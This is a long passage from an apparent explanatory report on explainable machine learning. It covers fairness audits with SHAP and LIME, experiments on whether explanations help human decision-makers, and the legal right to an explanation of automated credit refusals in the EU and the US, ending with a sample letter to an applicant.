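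A low AUC doesn't prove equal treatment, because the inspector may be too weak, so an auditor should try several inspectors. On one XGBoost model, the AUC ranged from 0.63 with a decision tree as the inspector to 0.82 with logistic regression. But logistic regression can miss differences too. Suppose a model subtracts one yes-or-no feature from another, and the two features always match in group A and always differ in group B. Each feature's attributions look the same in both groups, and only the combination reveals the group. Logistic regression would miss this because it adds up the features' separate effects.

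### When explanations are worse for one group

An auditor who relies on explanations also needs to know whether they are equally faithful for everyone. Balagopalan and colleagues measured how often LIME's surrogate made the same yes-or-no prediction as the black box, then compared groups. The table shows the results for neural networks, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
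|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 48,842 adults | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar exam results of 20,427 law students | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Deaths of 21,139 intensive-care patients | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending by 6,150 defendants | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For logistic regression models, which a linear surrogate can approximate more easily, no group fell more than 2.0 points short of the average. The disadvantaged group isn't always the minority. In the income data, the sex with the worse explanations fell short of the average by a third of the gap between the sexes, which implies that it made up about two-thirds of the people.

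SHAP showed no gaps when its explanations included all the features, but only because its attributions always add up to the prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, as people often do to keep them readable. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets with a broader set of measures, including stability. It found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, were more likely than some others to show disparities.

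An audit can be distorted if a surrogate is less faithful to the black box for one group than for another. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that when an auditor studies a surrogate instead of the black box, the error in the measured gap equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a black box approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and the surrogate wrongly approves another 1% of group A and 8% of group B. The surrogate's approval rates would be 61% and 58%, so the auditor would measure a gap of 3 points instead of 10. If the groups are equally large, the surrogate would still agree with the black box on more than 95% of applicants.

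The researchers tried to close the gaps by giving more weight to the cases that LIME's surrogate had got wrong. This helped with neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending data. They also balanced the groups in the training data for a different surrogate, a small decision tree, but this mostly made little difference.

Equally faithful explanations may not help everyone equally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that giving groups similar attributions is necessary but not sufficient, because people must also be able to understand an explanation and act on it. A letter telling an applicant to increase her savings is little use if she has no money left after rent.

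### Whether people notice unfairness

Explanations might also help people spot discrimination without a statistical audit. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on more than 160 crowd workers, using four styles of explanation. Some styles were better at exposing problems that affected the whole model, and others at exposing unfair differences between particular cases. People's earlier views about algorithms also influenced their reactions. Some explanations increased confidence in the algorithm's fairness, which is only a benefit if the algorithm is fair.

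An institution has little reason to rely on applicants or staff to find discrimination. A refused applicant sees one explanation and usually can't compare it with explanations for people from another group. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 medical papers and concluded that post-hoc explanations can help to identify possible bias, but that fairness also requires methods designed to measure or correct it, or to establish causes.

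### An order for the audit

1. Choose the fairness measure and say why it suits the decision. Check how the institution recorded the outcomes, since a biased record can hide a biased model.
2. Count the decisions for each group and report the uncertainty. In a group of eight applicants, one decision changes the approval rate by 12.5 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends different statistical tests for large and small groups, and stating when a group is too small to detect a gap of a given size.
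3. If there is a gap, use SHAP to divide it among the features, and try several inspectors. An inspector is worth running even if the approval rates are equal, since opposite effects may cancel out. Check that the explanations are about equally faithful for each group.
4. Test each suspicion directly. If postcode seems responsible, change applicants' postcodes and run the model again, then retrain it without postcode.
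5. Change the model or the decision rule, and repeat the count on new cases. Measure accuracy and the other kinds of fairness again as well.

The last step matters because a correction can satisfy a fairness measure but make the model much less useful. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a model on the law students' data alongside a second model that predicted each student's race from the first model's predictions. This pushed the first model towards equal selection rates. When they reduced the gap in those rates to about one percentage point, the model predicted that more than 99% of the students would pass the bar exam, so it could no longer identify many of those who were likely to fail.

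## Giving explanations to people who make decisions

Many models inform a person's decision instead of making it. For example, a fraud analyst sees a risk score before accepting or rejecting a payment, and a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis before making their own. Even an explanation that is faithful to the model may not improve these decisions, and may make them worse, so researchers have to test explanations on the people who will use them.

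### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A test of how explanations affect people's decisions needs at least two conditions. In one, people see each case with the model's prediction, and in the other they see an explanation as well. Both conditions use the same cases, or cases drawn at random from the same pool, and the researchers know the right answers. They measure accuracy, time, confidence and how often people follow the model when it is wrong. A third condition without the model shows how much the prediction itself helps.

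Some studies leave out the condition in which people see the prediction without an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the whole gain may have come from the predictions.

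Accuracy can also hide a change in how people use the advice. Suppose a model is right about 80 of every 100 payments, and an analyst reviews 100 in each condition:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Overruled the model when it was wrong | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 82 |

She gets 82 payments right with or without explanations, but with them she follows 14 of the model's 20 wrong predictions, compared with 8 without them. Researchers call this over-reliance. It matters most when the model's mistakes are expensive, such as rating a fraud as safe.

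Much of the medical literature doesn't show whether explanations affect clinicians' decisions. The 2026 review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covered 20 studies of AI for bedside scans. Fifteen didn't mention explanations, and none tested whether clinicians understood them or decided differently because of them. Of the 43 biomedical papers that Eshkiki and colleagues reviewed, only 44% proposed any validation with people.

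### Eight versions of SHAP and no explanation

Inês Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a test of this kind for *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, judged whether each of 3,735 cases was risky. The cases came from five datasets on card payments, two kinds of credit, personal income and the health of pregnant women.

The screen showed the model's score and the data for the case. For most cases, it also showed a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values, with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The other cases had no explanation, as a control. Each chart used one of eight versions of SHAP, which fill in unknown features differently, and participants didn't know which. The researchers computed all eight versions with the same type of neural network so that differences in the algorithm would not affect the comparison.

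The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The accuracy and confidence columns compare each version to giving no explanation, and the clarity column compares each version to the average explanation.

| Values for unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
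| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, with each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From a similar case with a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy or saved time. Confidence rose most with the conditional version. If people were highly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. The paper's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, because the effect was close to zero for one version and small and uncertain for the marginal version, which KernelSHAP uses.

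The accuracy result is also uncertain. If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, the most promising version, with an odds ratio of 1.19, would raise that to about 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 80%. The experiment therefore did not establish a benefit, but a useful one is still possible.

Standard quality scores poorly predicted which explanations people found clear. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score but the least clear explanations. The version in the last row had the best insertion score and concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, yet people found it confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on few features.

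Oliva and Lago-Fernández report a more encouraging result for their own score, which agrees with published ratings of emotional words and with the regions that people marked in photographs. This shows that high-scoring explanations resemble what people expect, but it doesn't test whether those explanations improve people's decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues didn't fully test this either. They compared the quality scores with clarity and confidence, but no version clearly changed accuracy, so there was no improvement for the scores to predict.

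Only five participants were professionals, and the experiment could not show how people's behaviour changes over months of use. Higher confidence also creates a risk of over-reliance, but it does not prove that people followed more wrong advice. Five of the seven authors worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, so they have relevant experience and a commercial interest in the subject. The research team published the data from all 3,735 reviews, so others can check the analysis.

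### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two earlier experiments, also involving Feedzai staff, used three professional fraud analysts and real payments that a model had found hard to classify. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues showed the analysts 200 payments without the model's score, 200 with it, and 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same analysts a year later on 500 new payments in each condition. They also added fake explanations, made of random features or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in a payment's time stamp.

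| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With random features | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
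| With irrelevant features | | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In 2021 the explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. In 2022 the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and the real explanations did no better than the fake ones. Analysts were nevertheless more confident with the real explanations than with the fake ones. They were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with the score alone.

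The experiments differed in ways that affect the results. Half of the payments in 2021 were fraudulent, compared with a realistic 15% in 2022. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, which is better than any condition in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue as well:

revenue lost = cost of wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

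Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs the shop an estimated $300 in lost goods, penalties and further fraud. Blocking an honest payment of $100 costs an estimated $80, since the customer may pay another way. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest losses, although neither difference was statistically significant.

Three analysts are too few to represent a profession. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or boredom may have affected the comparison. The time per decision in 2022 includes ten minutes for every case an analyst passed to a senior colleague, which is partly why the score appeared to save so much time.

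### Why people follow wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* whether people working with a model could do better than either alone. In earlier studies, explanations had improved people's accuracy, but the model would have done better by itself. For example, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from a model that was right 87% of the time.

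Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and models had similar accuracy, and recruited 1,626 crowd workers. On beer reviews, people working alone judged the reviewer's opinion correctly 82% of the time, and the model was correct 84% of the time. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Accuracy was 88% for people who also saw an explanation.

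That small change combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explanations improved people's decisions when the model was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception. Most people could tell on their own when the model had misjudged one, and because they saw the right answer after every review, they may have learned to trust the model less.

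The 2025 study *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a related problem that medical researchers call the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can lead people to trust the advice.

A readable model doesn't prevent this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in New York. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula. The model used either two features or eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely.

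The model also set far too high a price on some unusual flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting these errors, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. Someone looking for faults may find them by reading a model, as the doctors did with asthma and pneumonia, but someone pricing one flat after another may overlook them even when the formula is visible.

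Training in machine learning only partly protects people from misreading explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a readable additive model on census data with several planted faults. On average, each noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for. For instance, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four people found this suspicious. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

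Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, few of whom could accurately describe what the charts showed. Those given SHAP charts misread them more often than those given charts of the additive model. Some participants saw charts altered to show the least important features as the most important. They had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Several people the researchers had watched before the survey trusted the tools because they were popular.

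### Where explanations have helped

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

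The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). This is evidence for explanations, but it comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants or models. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not correct for the many comparisons they made. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

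Results in medical imaging look more promising. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Of these, 23 reported improvements and four found no significant change. But many of the studies compared clinicians before and after they received help. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. This comparison doesn't establish how much the explanations contributed. The review also found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments.

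A 2025 experiment on skin cancer, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did separate the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. Its 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without the disease) of 79.9% with the model's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. The difference was statistically significant but small. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse, so the average gain is a poor guide to how explanations affect any one doctor.

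Explanations seem to help most when they contain information that people lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to measure this. People are bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. They barely improved at judging whether a review was positive, because most people can already do this and highlighting the review's words gave them little new information. The fraud analysts may also have learned little from the explanations, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on signals that the analysts would have noticed anyway.

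An explanation can also help by making people reconsider their answers. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) found that laypeople reading radiology reports sometimes switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing an explanation of a prediction that was also wrong.

Researchers can also train a model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. With explanations from a model trained on real people's decisions, participants were right 63.8% of the time, more often than with any of five other kinds of explanation. None of the other kinds raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%.

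The researchers also tried training on decisions by a language model standing in for the participants, but this worked less well. With the original, untrained explanations, the language model was right 76.4% of the time, while real people did little better than chance. Simulated users can therefore make an explanation look far more helpful than it is.

### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's may help them notice its mistakes. In the third flat-price experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each price first. People who then saw the model's formula corrected its errors on unusual flats better than people had in the first two experiments. This comparison is across separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised test.

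They did randomise another remedy in the fourth experiment, a warning that a flat had an unusual layout. With the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the errors about as well as people who didn't. The warning directs attention to the case itself, where the evidence of a mistake was. It only works for oddities that the software can recognise, and the model can also be wrong about a case that looks ordinary.

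Showing evidence for and against a prediction has been less successful. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that supported each of the two most likely answers, in different colours. Compared with highlighting only one side, this seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice, and overall accuracy didn't improve. An adaptive version showed both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but doubting the model helps only if the person can work out the right answer, and accuracy was no better than with the confidence figure alone.

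Making explanations more persuasive does not solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the model's predictions were more accurate than the model. The share was similar among people given neutral explanations and lower among those given explanations written to persuade.

People may also learn when to distrust a model if they find out how their decisions turned out. Researchers have seldom tested this. The meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) includes only ten studies that gave people feedback during the main task, and several of those had no explanations. A fraud team could show analysts the confirmed outcomes of last month's cases, but a lender can't do this for the applicants it refused.

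### What to measure before deployment

A team should run its test with the people who will use the system, on cases that match the variety and frequency of those they will see at work. It should decide in advance how serious each type of mistake is, and report results separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording when clinicians overrule the model and whether the model fails more often for particular groups of patients.

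A condition with random explanations is worth adding, because it shows whether any benefit comes from the content or just from having more to read. Each person should go through the conditions in a random order. Asking people about clarity and confidence helps improve the design, but the fraud experiments show that their answers can't replace measuring their decisions.

The test also has to be large enough. By a standard calculation, it needs about 2,600 independent reviews in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%. The 2022 fraud experiment had 500 in each condition, enough to reliably detect only a rise of about seven points or more. Reviews by the same person tend to resemble each other, so recruiting more reviewers usually helps more than giving each of them more cases.

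If explanations slow people down without improving their decisions, the team can leave the explanations off the main screen and keep them available for developers and auditors. If the team does show them to users, it should repeat the measurements after a few months, because users may learn to ignore the explanations or come to depend on them.

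## Answering a person's legal right to an explanation

Suppose Marta, who lives in Vienna, applies online for a loan of €8,000. The bank's model estimates a 74% chance that she will repay. The bank requires 80%, so its software refuses her within seconds, and no employee looks at her case. When she asks why, the law sets the minimum the bank must tell her. The explanation that would help her depends on whether she wants to understand the refusal, improve her chances next time or get this decision reversed.

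### What the GDPR gives her

Marta's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The bank normally has a month to reply.

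Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, which is part of its non-binding introduction. Two judgments have largely settled the question.

The SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. As Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The person can therefore ask the agency for an explanation. Otherwise, the agency could say that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision, while the lender might not know how the agency calculated it.

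In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an agency's automated credit assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

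An expert advising the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her data, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and a year of other people's scores to check these against. The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, and a spreadsheet of SHAP values without commentary would probably fail for the same reason.

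*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. The Court suggests this but doesn't require it, and it is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did.

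Górski cites earlier rulings by courts in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the weights they used across all cases. Those rulings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, which gives people a right to an explanation of their own result.

### Newer European laws

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only if no human plays a meaningful part, so a bank might try to avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which Member States must apply from 20 November 2026, closes much of this gap for consumer loans. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Marta can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and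 ask the bank to review the refusal.

The directive also limits what the bank may consider. According to the European Parliament's summary, the bank must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and social networks don't count as an external source. An explanation that mentioned Marta's online contacts would therefore reveal a breach of the directive.

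Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that amendments published in July 2026 postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the main duties for those systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so it appears to apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But a bank could argue that people can't use this right until the classification rules apply, because the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk.

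Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it covers only cases where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, and the directive does. Either way, Marta's safest course is to rely on the GDPR and Austria's version of the directive.

### Reason codes in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give an applicant the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Lenders usually give short standard reasons, known as reason codes, such as "length of employment". The regulation's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also says that the lender need not explain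 how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter that satisfies the regulation could still fall short of European requirements.

The commentary accepts two ways for a lender to choose the reasons it gives when its model adds up points. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. These differences are exactly the marginal SHAP values for such a model when the comparison group is the background data.

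Suppose Marta's bank used a model of this kind, with points measured in percentage points of repayment probability. The average estimate is 82% for people who only just passed and 78% for all applicants:

| Factor | Compared with people who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −6 | −2 |
| Repayments on other debts | −4 | −5 |
| Time in current job | −1 | −1 |
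| Income | +3 | +4 |
| Total | −8 | −4 |

Both methods are acceptable, but they give different main reasons. People who barely passed had few missed payments, so Marta's stand out more in that comparison. The bank should choose its comparison group in advance and name it in the letter.

Lenders using a black box can rank SHAP values in the same way, combine related features and translate them into reason codes. The ranking has all the weaknesses described earlier, including its dependence on how SHAP fills in unknown features. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender using post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't tick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if it isn't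 the real one. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check a circular's status before relying on it, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

### Understanding, changing and contesting

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse (getting a different decision in future) from contestability (having grounds to demand that the decision-maker revoke or review a past decision). When a bank refuses an applicant, recourse presumes that the refusal was right and that the applicant should change, whereas contesting the refusal means arguing that the bank should change its decision.

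| | Understand the refusal | Succeed next time | Contest this refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Shows which features the model responds to near her case, if the surrogate fits | Gives a direction, but not how far she has to go | Can reveal odd behaviour nearby |
| SHAP | Shows what separates her from a stated comparison group | A negative value doesn't mean that changing the feature would help | Can suggest which data to check first |
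| Counterfactual | Shows one change that would have led to approval, out of many | Useful if she can make the change | Strong evidence if the changed feature is one the bank may not use |

For recourse, the bank might tell Marta that she would have been approved if her monthly repayments had been €150 lower. This tells her what would have to be different but not how to achieve it. If she paid off a loan with her savings, having less saved might reduce her estimate again. The bank could also replace its model before she reapplies.

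A counterfactual that helps someone contest a refusal may not help them reapply, as in the earlier example about being ten years younger. One explanation is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

### An error nearby may not be an error in her case

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even if an explanation shows the model doing something absurd, and the applicant is right that it is absurd, it doesn't follow that the refusal should be overturned.

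A decision tree trained on German credit data refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Asking for more money should hardly make someone a safer borrower, so the model must be wrong somewhere, but its mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

One of their mathematical examples, slightly adapted, shows this. Suppose a single feature, from 0 to 1, equals an applicant's true chance of repaying. The bank approves anyone with an estimate above 50%, but its model wrongly doubles the feature whenever it is below 0.5:

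| Applicant's feature | True chance | Model's estimate | Bank's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 is right that someone almost identical would have got the loan. The two should be treated the same, which means refusing both.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict like this guarantees at least one wrong decision in the neighbourhood. Anchors can support a similar conclusion. A LIME weight with the wrong sign establishes even less. If the surrogate fits well enough, some nearby estimate must be inaccurate, but every nearby decision may still be right. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a counterfactual version of SHAP weaker still, because it relies on outputs far from the applicant.

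The German tree is an extreme case. It classified about 68% of the test applicants correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70%, so no sensible bank would use it. The logical point doesn't depend on the tree's quality, but a well-tested model should produce fewer such absurdities. When one appears, a human still has good reason to review the case.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

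Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence, each relying on the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay.

**Equally good models disagree.** The bank could repeat its training process 100 times with different random choices and ask each model about Marta. Suppose 38 approve her and 62 refuse. If approval is the right decision, 62% of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is right, 38% are. Therefore

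chance that a model from this process is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

which is 38% here. The bound assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

A high figure is a strong argument for a human review, but it can't prove that the refusal is wrong, because the smaller of the two shares never exceeds 50%. The bound also doesn't show whether the bank's model agrees with the majority. If 90 of 100 models approved Marta and the bank happened to use one of the ten that refused her, the bound would be only 10%, although her case would be much stronger. The bank should therefore report both shares and its own model's decision.

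**The data are wrong.** A credit register may hold a duplicate entry or another person's debt. If Marta proves the mistake and the model approves her with the correct data, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. She needs to see the data the bank used and, ideally, to run the model with other values. This is the most practical of the three because it requires no new models and both sides can check the result.

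**The bank overlooked a fact.** Marta might have a signed contract for a better job that starts next month. The model has no feature for this, so nobody can rerun it with the contract included, and she has to persuade a human that the contract matters enough to change the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that decisions based on more facts are wrong no more often on average, provided the probabilities are accurate. This holds if the bank approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but it can fail if the threshold is 80%. Suppose each applicant in a group has an 85% chance of repaying. The bank approves them all and is wrong about 15% of them. A new fact then reveals that half are certain to repay and the other half have a 70% chance. The bank now refuses the second half, 70% of whom would have repaid, so it is wrong about 35% of the whole group. Its losses still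 fall, because an 80% threshold makes sense only if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer. More facts help the bank on average, but they don't always reduce unjust refusals. Marta can avoid this risk if the bank considers new facts only when an applicant chooses to submit them.

They argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is good for incorrect data, since people have a right to see and correct their data, and for overlooked facts, since Article 22 lets them give their point of view. It is more speculative for the 100 models, because under the 2025 judgment the company must explain the procedure it actually applied, and these models played no part in it.

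### When a counterfactual is enough to contest

Huang and Grote give counterfactuals a larger role. If a company's model rejects a job applicant but would have offered him an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to demand that the company revoke the decision. This holds even if race wasn't the main reason or some smaller change would also have got him the interview.

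This is compatible with the argument about nearby errors. Freiesleben and colleagues leave ethical objections aside and ask whether the decision was wrong by the bank's own standards. A refusal that depended on race can be unlawful even if the applicant would have defaulted. Huang and Grote also require less of the evidence, which they count as sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error and so triggers a review, even if it doesn't settle the outcome.

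It is hard to choose the right counterfactual. A model might reject a job applicant who would still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but would be hired if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes to five such features takes 31 counterfactuals. The company also has an incentive to choose a harmless one, such as "with a PhD, you would have got the job".

Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find data errors, because the one the applicant receives may not involve the incorrect entry. Showing her the record is simpler. But a counterfactual can prompt her to supply an overlooked fact. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan and would not have if he ate meat. This makes sense for most vegans, who may get too little iron, but he has thalassaemia, which tends to cause too much iron.

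One proposed remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Unlimited questions could let someone copy the model or infer other people's private data. Case workers cost money, so this approach suits mortgages better than phone contracts.

### Reasons that a person can argue with

Górski objects to technical explanations for a different reason. A judge's ruling sets out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. It doesn't describe what happened in the judge's brain, and a judge can't justify it just by saying that an expert recommended the result. Górski thinks that a bank should meet a similar standard, and that sending applicants weights or attributions creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the bank formally complies but applicants learn nothing useful.

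He is right that Marta needs to know why the bank considers missed payments relevant and which rule it applied. But a justification can be convincing without giving the actual reasons. The Austrian agency's statement about equal weighting was easy to read but didn't explain the refusal. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, but acknowledges that the models may invent facts. The bank should therefore first establish what its model did, check that account, and only then justify the decision.

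### A sample answer

Here is a letter the bank could send Marta, with the evidence it needs for each part:

| What the letter says | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "We refused your application because our automated system estimated a 74% chance that you would repay the loan. We require at least 80%." | The stored output, the model version and the lending policy |
| "The system used your income (€2,100 a month), repayments on other debts (€620 a month), missed payments in the past year (two) and time in your current job (eight months). Please tell us if any of this is wrong." | The exact inputs, with the source of each |
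| "We consider missed payments because customers who have missed some recently are more likely to miss others." | Repayment records, which the bank has checked for this type of loan |
| "Compared with people we only just approved, your missed payments lowered the estimate most, followed by your other repayments." | Marginal SHAP values with that comparison group, repeated and checked by changing each feature |
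| "With one missed payment instead of two, and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 81% and we would have approved the loan." | A direct run of the same model |
| "Your case was close. We built 100 similar versions of the system, and 38 of them would have approved you." | Retraining with the same process and similar accuracy on held-back cases |
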